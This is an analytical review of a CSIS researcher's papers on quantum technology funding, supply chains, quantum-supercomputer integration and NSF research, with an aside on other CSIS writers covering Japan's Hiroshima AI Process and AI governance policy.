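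In CSIS's *Leveraging SBIR for Quantum Commercialization and Supply Chain Growth*, Singerman and Tomoshige count 575 first-phase and 287 second-phase awards for quantum technology from 2015 to 2023, worth about $400 million in total. That is about $44 million a year from a program that gave out $4.12 billion in 2022. Quantum projects received 1.7 percent of the Defense Department's awards. Singerman and Tomoshige consider this share too small given the technology's importance, but they do not propose a better percentage.

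Their main evidence comes from 18 companies in Colorado that won awards. Most have fewer than 50 employees, and many make parts that the rest of the industry needs, such as lasers and cooling equipment. One, Maybell Quantum, won a second-phase award in 2023 to scale up production of cables for very cold machines. It raised more than $25 million from private investors the next year.

All 18 companies won grants, so the study cannot show how they would have done without the money. Maybell may have attracted investors because of its award, or the government and the investors may both have noticed a good company. A comparison with Colorado companies that applied and were turned down would be more informative. Singerman and Tomoshige do have broader support from the National Academies, which reviewed SBIR at Congress's request and found it effective, especially for early-stage technologies.

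They recommend that agencies choose more quantum topics, reserve more money for first-time applicants and quickly offer further funding to successful projects. The Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry group, could identify the parts its members lack and introduce grant winners to customers. They cite a 2024 NIST funding offer as a precedent for a dedicated quantum fund. It made up to $54 million from the CHIPS and Science Act available to small companies working on chip measurement, with individual awards of up to $283,500 in the first phase and $1.91 million in the second. They also praise Montgomery County, Maryland, for reimbursing companies up to $5,000 for help with a first application.

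Congress has already acted on part of this by voting to extend SBIR to September 2031. The House passed the bill on March 17, 2026, about two weeks before the paper appeared. According to CSIS's *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation*, the bill gives companies more help with commercialization and encourages new applicants. Agencies still choose their own topics, so any shift toward quantum technology would depend on them.

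### Helium, lasers and other physical needs

By September 2026, Tomoshige was writing about what might hold the industry back if demand did arrive. In CSIS's *Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure*, which he wrote alone, he argues that each type of quantum computer has its own bottleneck. Superconducting and silicon spin machines need refrigerators that use helium-3, a scarce form of helium, to cool them to 10 to 20 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Machines that use neutral atoms or trapped ions generally don't need these refrigerators, but they do need very stable lasers, precision optics and vacuum equipment. Electricity, which has been a major constraint for AI data centers, is unlikely to be the first limit for either group.

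Tomoshige first recommends that federal agencies plan for several futures, including one in which superconducting machines dominate and one in which several types coexist. If the agencies find a likely shortage, he wants the government to support new suppliers at home and in allied countries. He also recommends simpler permits for quantum facilities, training for technicians, and pilot sites that record how much helium and cooling water the machines use.

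This plan is more cautious than the one from March. It starts with cheap studies and commits money only where they reveal a problem, so it depends less on guessing which type of computer will succeed. But Tomoshige doesn't estimate how much helium-3 the industry would need or how much is available, even though he cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that modeled the use of helium-3 and other resources in six scenarios up to 2045. Without these figures, it's hard to judge how urgent the problem is.

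The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, had covered many of the same topics six months earlier. CNAS (2026) also examines supply chains by type of hardware, and distinguishes between dependence on foreign suppliers, a lack of domestic capacity, and parts that do not perform well enough. It recommends making the industrial base a central part of national quantum strategy. Tomoshige and Singerman's March papers share that aim but focus mostly on funding and demand. The two approaches are complementary, since a list of weak points like CNAS's would help agencies decide which suppliers should get SBIR grants.

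CSIS's commission on quantum leadership had also argued for more federal money, calling in January 2025 for funding to be doubled. Its report, *U.S. Quantum Leadership* (Rogers, 2025), also recommends a stronger industrial base, faster commercialization, more training and international partnerships. Federici quotes the commission's view that markets alone may not keep the United States ahead, and that this will change as the technology matures. Tomoshige and Singerman share this premise. Their deadline for companies to enter the commercial market is one way to ensure that government support eventually ends.

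### Chicago and Tokyo

Tomoshige and Singerman want federal and state governments to support regional quantum clusters for decades rather than for two or three years at a time. The Chicago report describes one such cluster, and Tomoshige's later report on Texas does much the same for chips. CSIS lists the Chicago report among his work, but its summary page names only Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, so the report's conclusions are not good evidence of his own views.

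In *Chicago's Emerging Quantum Innovation Cluster*, Wessner and Howell credit the region's growth to its universities, two national laboratories and heavy state investment, including a new quantum and microelectronics park. They write that Chicago now needs more trained workers, stronger suppliers and a faster route from research to products. Licitra, writing for an association of research universities in *Research Universities Anchor Chicago's Emerging Quantum Cluster, Report Finds*, says the report calls the area's research and educational institutions its greatest asset by far. The University of Chicago has done the most to build the cluster. The association has reason to emphasize universities, but the emphasis also fits Colorado, where companies grew up around JILA.

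These papers mention Japan only briefly, as one of several allies that could do joint research with the US military. The closest link to Japan is a half-day symposium in Tokyo on October 30, 2025, which RAI organized with Keio University's Quantum Computing Center. ThreatBeat's *Japan's quantum ecosystem* lists the Japanese government's Cabinet Office and the industry alliance Q-STAR among the partners. According to Keio University's *Keio J-PEAKS Monthly Update* (2025), participants discussed how partnerships and investment could speed the growth of quantum industries. In a panel on American clusters, the head of NY Creates, a New York technology development organization, described the state's companies and universities.

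There is no record of Tomoshige speaking at or organizing the symposium. He was already working on quantum technology for RAI and had a degree from the host university, so he may well have helped, but that is a guess.

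## What has he written about artificial intelligence?

Tomoshige does not appear to have published anything on AI safety, AI regulation or the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on voluntary rules for developers of advanced AI. His work on quantum technology and research funding mentions AI, usually as a comparison or an example. CSIS has published several papers on Japan's AI policy by other writers, including Hiroki Habuka and Tagui Ichikawa.

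### The search for work on AI governance

English searches found no text by him about how to govern AI. They combined his name with AI, the Hiroshima AI Process and interviews, and one covered the news. Japanese searches also found nothing, but that result means little because they relied on a guess at the characters in his name. Talks and podcasts were not searched separately. He has recorded at least four podcast episodes on quantum technology, and AI may have come up in them.

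He could also have written about AI in a paper that isn't among his known publications. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, in the middle of the long gap in those publications. CSIS does not name AI among his subjects, but the list in his biography there ends with "other science and technology policies", which could include it. The absence of AI governance from his known subjects doesn't show what he thinks of it.

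His colleagues in RAI do write about AI. CSIS lists a May 2026 newsletter by Shruti Sharma on training AI workers, an October 2025 post by Chris Borges and Yutong Deng on federal research funding and American leadership in AI, and a September 2026 report by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell on AI and a shortage of memory chips. Judging by their titles, all three are about what the AI industry needs in order to grow, and Tomoshige approaches AI in much the same way.

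### AI's electricity shortage as a warning

Tomoshige writes most about AI in his September 2026 CSIS commentary on the physical needs of quantum computers, where he uses it to show what happens when planning starts too late. Demand for AI data centers grew faster than American utilities and regulators expected, and they are now rushing to expand the electricity supply. Tomoshige doesn't expect quantum computing to follow the same path, and he calls commercial demand for it far less certain. But he writes that it may become a commercial industry in the early 2030s, and that its suppliers, buildings and technicians will take years to prepare.

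To show how fast AI has grown, he cites an estimate by the research company BloombergNEF that the 14 largest data center companies will invest nearly $750 billion in 2026, up from less than $450 billion in 2025. He adds that peak US electricity demand could rise by about 84 gigawatts by 2030, which he compares to everything Texas consumes. Gigawatts measure power at a given moment, so the comparison holds only for the state's peak demand. He also wrongly says national demand has been fairly flat since the 1970s. Electricity use roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s before leveling off.

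These mistakes don't affect his main point, but the investment figures raise a problem for it. If spending on data centers rose by about two-thirds in a year, the industry grew very quickly despite the lack of electricity. The shortage may have raised costs or delayed some projects, but Tomoshige doesn't estimate either, so readers can't tell how much earlier planning would have saved or how much it would be worth spending to spare the quantum industry the same trouble.

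Tomoshige also uses AI as a comparison for quantum computing. When AI becomes cheaper to run, people find more uses for it and send more queries, so total electricity consumption can rise, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. He thinks better quantum computers could increase demand for specialized parts and materials in the same way. That depends on how many uses people would have for a cheaper machine. AI already had a great many, but Tomoshige and Sharma had written in March that quantum computers had shown no clear advantage in practical work outside narrow laboratory settings.

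Two of his recommendations involve AI directly. Some companies that could make lasers and optical parts for quantum computers are busy with AI customers, whose market is growing faster, and he wants government incentives to take account of this. Quantum companies therefore compete with AI companies for suppliers as well as for investors' money. He and Singerman had discussed the competition for investment in their paper on government buying. He also proposes simpler permits, modeled on what agencies are doing for AI data centers. This proposal is the closest he comes to a position on AI policy, and he does not discuss objections to faster data center permits, such as the effect on local water supplies or electricity bills.

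### The National Science Foundation's part in AI

Tomoshige's April 2026 issue of CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* is a short defense of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Congress created the agency in 1950 to promote science, health and prosperity, and to "secure the national defense". Tomoshige thinks people often overlook the last purpose. He names AI as one of six fields in which NSF grants supported advances, often decades before the military used them. The others are quantum technology, biotechnology, telecommunications, microelectronics and cybersecurity.

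His one specific example from AI is Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI. The company worked early on with national laboratories and with university researchers, most of whom had NSF funding. Tomoshige writes that Nvidia learned from them what kind of computing machine learning needs, long before AI was a mainstream business. The account is plausible, but it comes from Nvidia itself, and he doesn't name a grant, a laboratory or a year. It suggests that public research money can help a company in ways nobody planned, which is a good argument for funding basic science, but it doesn't show how much of Nvidia's success came from the NSF.

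As broader evidence, he reports that 7,745 "defense prime patents" cited NSF research between 2000 and 2022. He does not define the term, but it seems to mean patents held by companies with direct Defense Department contracts. IBM had more than 500 of the 7,745 patents, Google more than 350, Microsoft roughly 250 and Qualcomm about 170.

If so, the number is weaker evidence about defense than he suggests. Google and Microsoft sell to the Pentagon, but most of their patents are for civilian products, and his list of companies also includes Apple and the medical device maker Boston Scientific. He does not say how many patents these companies received in total, so 7,745 could be a large or small share. He also does not compare the NSF with other public funders, such as the Pentagon's own research agencies. A citation is also weak evidence of influence, because inventors and patent examiners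 cite earlier work for many reasons, including to show how an invention differs from it. The count does show that large technology companies regularly build on or near research that the NSF paid for.

The newsletter ends with a call for sustained investment but doesn't name an amount or mention the budget debate of the time. Six weeks later, Jake Fitzpatrick and Chris Borges wrote an issue of the same newsletter about proposed cuts to federal research spending in 2027.

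### Joining quantum computers to supercomputers

In March 2026, Tomoshige and Sharma published *Pioneering Quantum-Supercomputing Integration*, a CSIS commentary about machines that combine a quantum computer with an ordinary supercomputer. The commentary never mentions AI. The uses it lists for supercomputers include weather forecasting, drug development, materials design and nuclear weapons simulation.

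They start from the limits of ordinary chips. Shrinking transistors no longer improves performance as quickly or saves as much power as it did, so ever larger supercomputers need more electricity than is practical. A quantum computer could take over some of the hardest calculations, but it can't replace the supercomputer. In the combined system, the supercomputer prepares the data and passes on the part of the problem that suits the quantum processor, such as simulating a molecule or finding the best of a huge number of options. It then analyzes the result. If the two machines are in the same place with a fast connection, the supercomputer can also detect and correct the quantum processor's errors while it runs.

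This requires software that decides which machine does each task and merges the answers. Tomoshige and Sharma want it to have separate layers, as supercomputer software does, so that engineers can improve one without rebuilding the rest. They are undecided about when to set common standards. If the industry settles on them too early, it could lock in poor designs, and if it waits too long, every company will have its own incompatible system. They ask companies and researchers to coordinate closely but don't suggest who should decide.

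Tomoshige and Sharma argue that the United States leads in both supercomputers and quantum computers but is behind Europe and Japan in combining them. Eight European supercomputer centers are adding quantum computers under a joint program. Six had signed contracts, and most of those had their machines installed. Japan paired its Fugaku supercomputer with a quantum computer in 2023 and is building a national network around it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a budget of $125 million through 2030 and has announced two small quantum computers. Massachusetts has a $16 million project, which Tomoshige and Sharma call the first significant investment of this kind by a state, although $11 million comes from the company QuEra.

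Some of this was probably out of date when it appeared. The commentary came out in March 2026 but says that a Japanese supercomputer "will be paired" with three quantum computers in 2025, so much of the research seems to date from the year before. In their January study, Tomoshige and Singerman found Chinese research to be limited in this area alone, which is probably why the comparison leaves out China. The countries ahead of the United States are therefore allies, so falling behind is less of a security problem than the commentary's language about strategic necessity implies.

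The machines' origins also complicate the comparison. Japan is installing quantum computers from the American companies IBM and QuEra, while Oak Ridge chose one from IQM, a Finnish company, and one from Quantum Brilliance, which began in Australia. Tomoshige and Sharma argue that early installations help a country's quantum companies by giving them customers. By that reasoning, Japan's program is already helping the American industry. The two researchers want the U.S. government to support companies whose technology fits national priorities, but do not say whether a foreign company could qualify.

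They recommend more federal money for test facilities, open-source software and training for people who understand both kinds of computer. They want the new facilities to be open to researchers from universities, national laboratories and companies. They do not estimate the cost but note that the National Quantum Initiative Act, the main US law on quantum research, has no specific budget for large combined systems.

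Tomoshige and Sharma concede that commercial quantum computing could be a decade or more away, and argue that this uncertainty strengthens the case for investing. They see combined systems as a hedge, because the United States would gain experience and better supercomputing whatever happened. That is a good reason to install a few small machines and train people on them, but a weaker one to buy large machines, which could be obsolete before quantum computers are useful. They do not say how much investment would be enough for a hedge.

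### Who writes about Japan's AI policy at CSIS

Japan used its G7 presidency to launch the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) describes it as an effort to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Yoshinaga's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) explains that the process produced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. In May 2024, Prime Minister Kishida announced a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that support the process. According to the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, then led a task force to design a way for organizations to report on their compliance, and NTT took part.

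Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs connects this work with economic competition. Its *AI Diplomacy* says AI now directly affects national power, and lists expanding Japan's AI business abroad as one way to encourage innovation. At CSIS, other people rather than Tomoshige have written about the process, although these concerns are close to the economic security questions he studied in Japan.

Habuka has written the most. He is a non-resident senior associate at the Wadhwani AI Center and a research professor at Kyoto University's law school, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*. He previously led projects on AI and other digital regulation at Japan's economy ministry, METI, so he knows the government's approach firsthand but is not a detached observer.

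His paper on the Hiroshima AI Process is *Shaping Global AI Governance*, published by CSIS. David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University probably co-wrote it, since the two published a journal article with nearly the same title. That article, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), argues for developing the process into a common framework that advances human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

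Habuka covers Japan's AI Promotion Act in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*. The Diet passed the law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. He mainly argues that Japan can rely largely on existing laws, adjust its guidance as the technology changes, and help countries make their different AI rules work together.

Ichikawa (2025) wrote about the same policy in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, part of the Japan Chair's series by visiting experts. Ichikawa argues that Japan's culture and society have led the country to promote innovation, prefer flexible guidelines to binding rules, and seek AI systems that can operate across borders.
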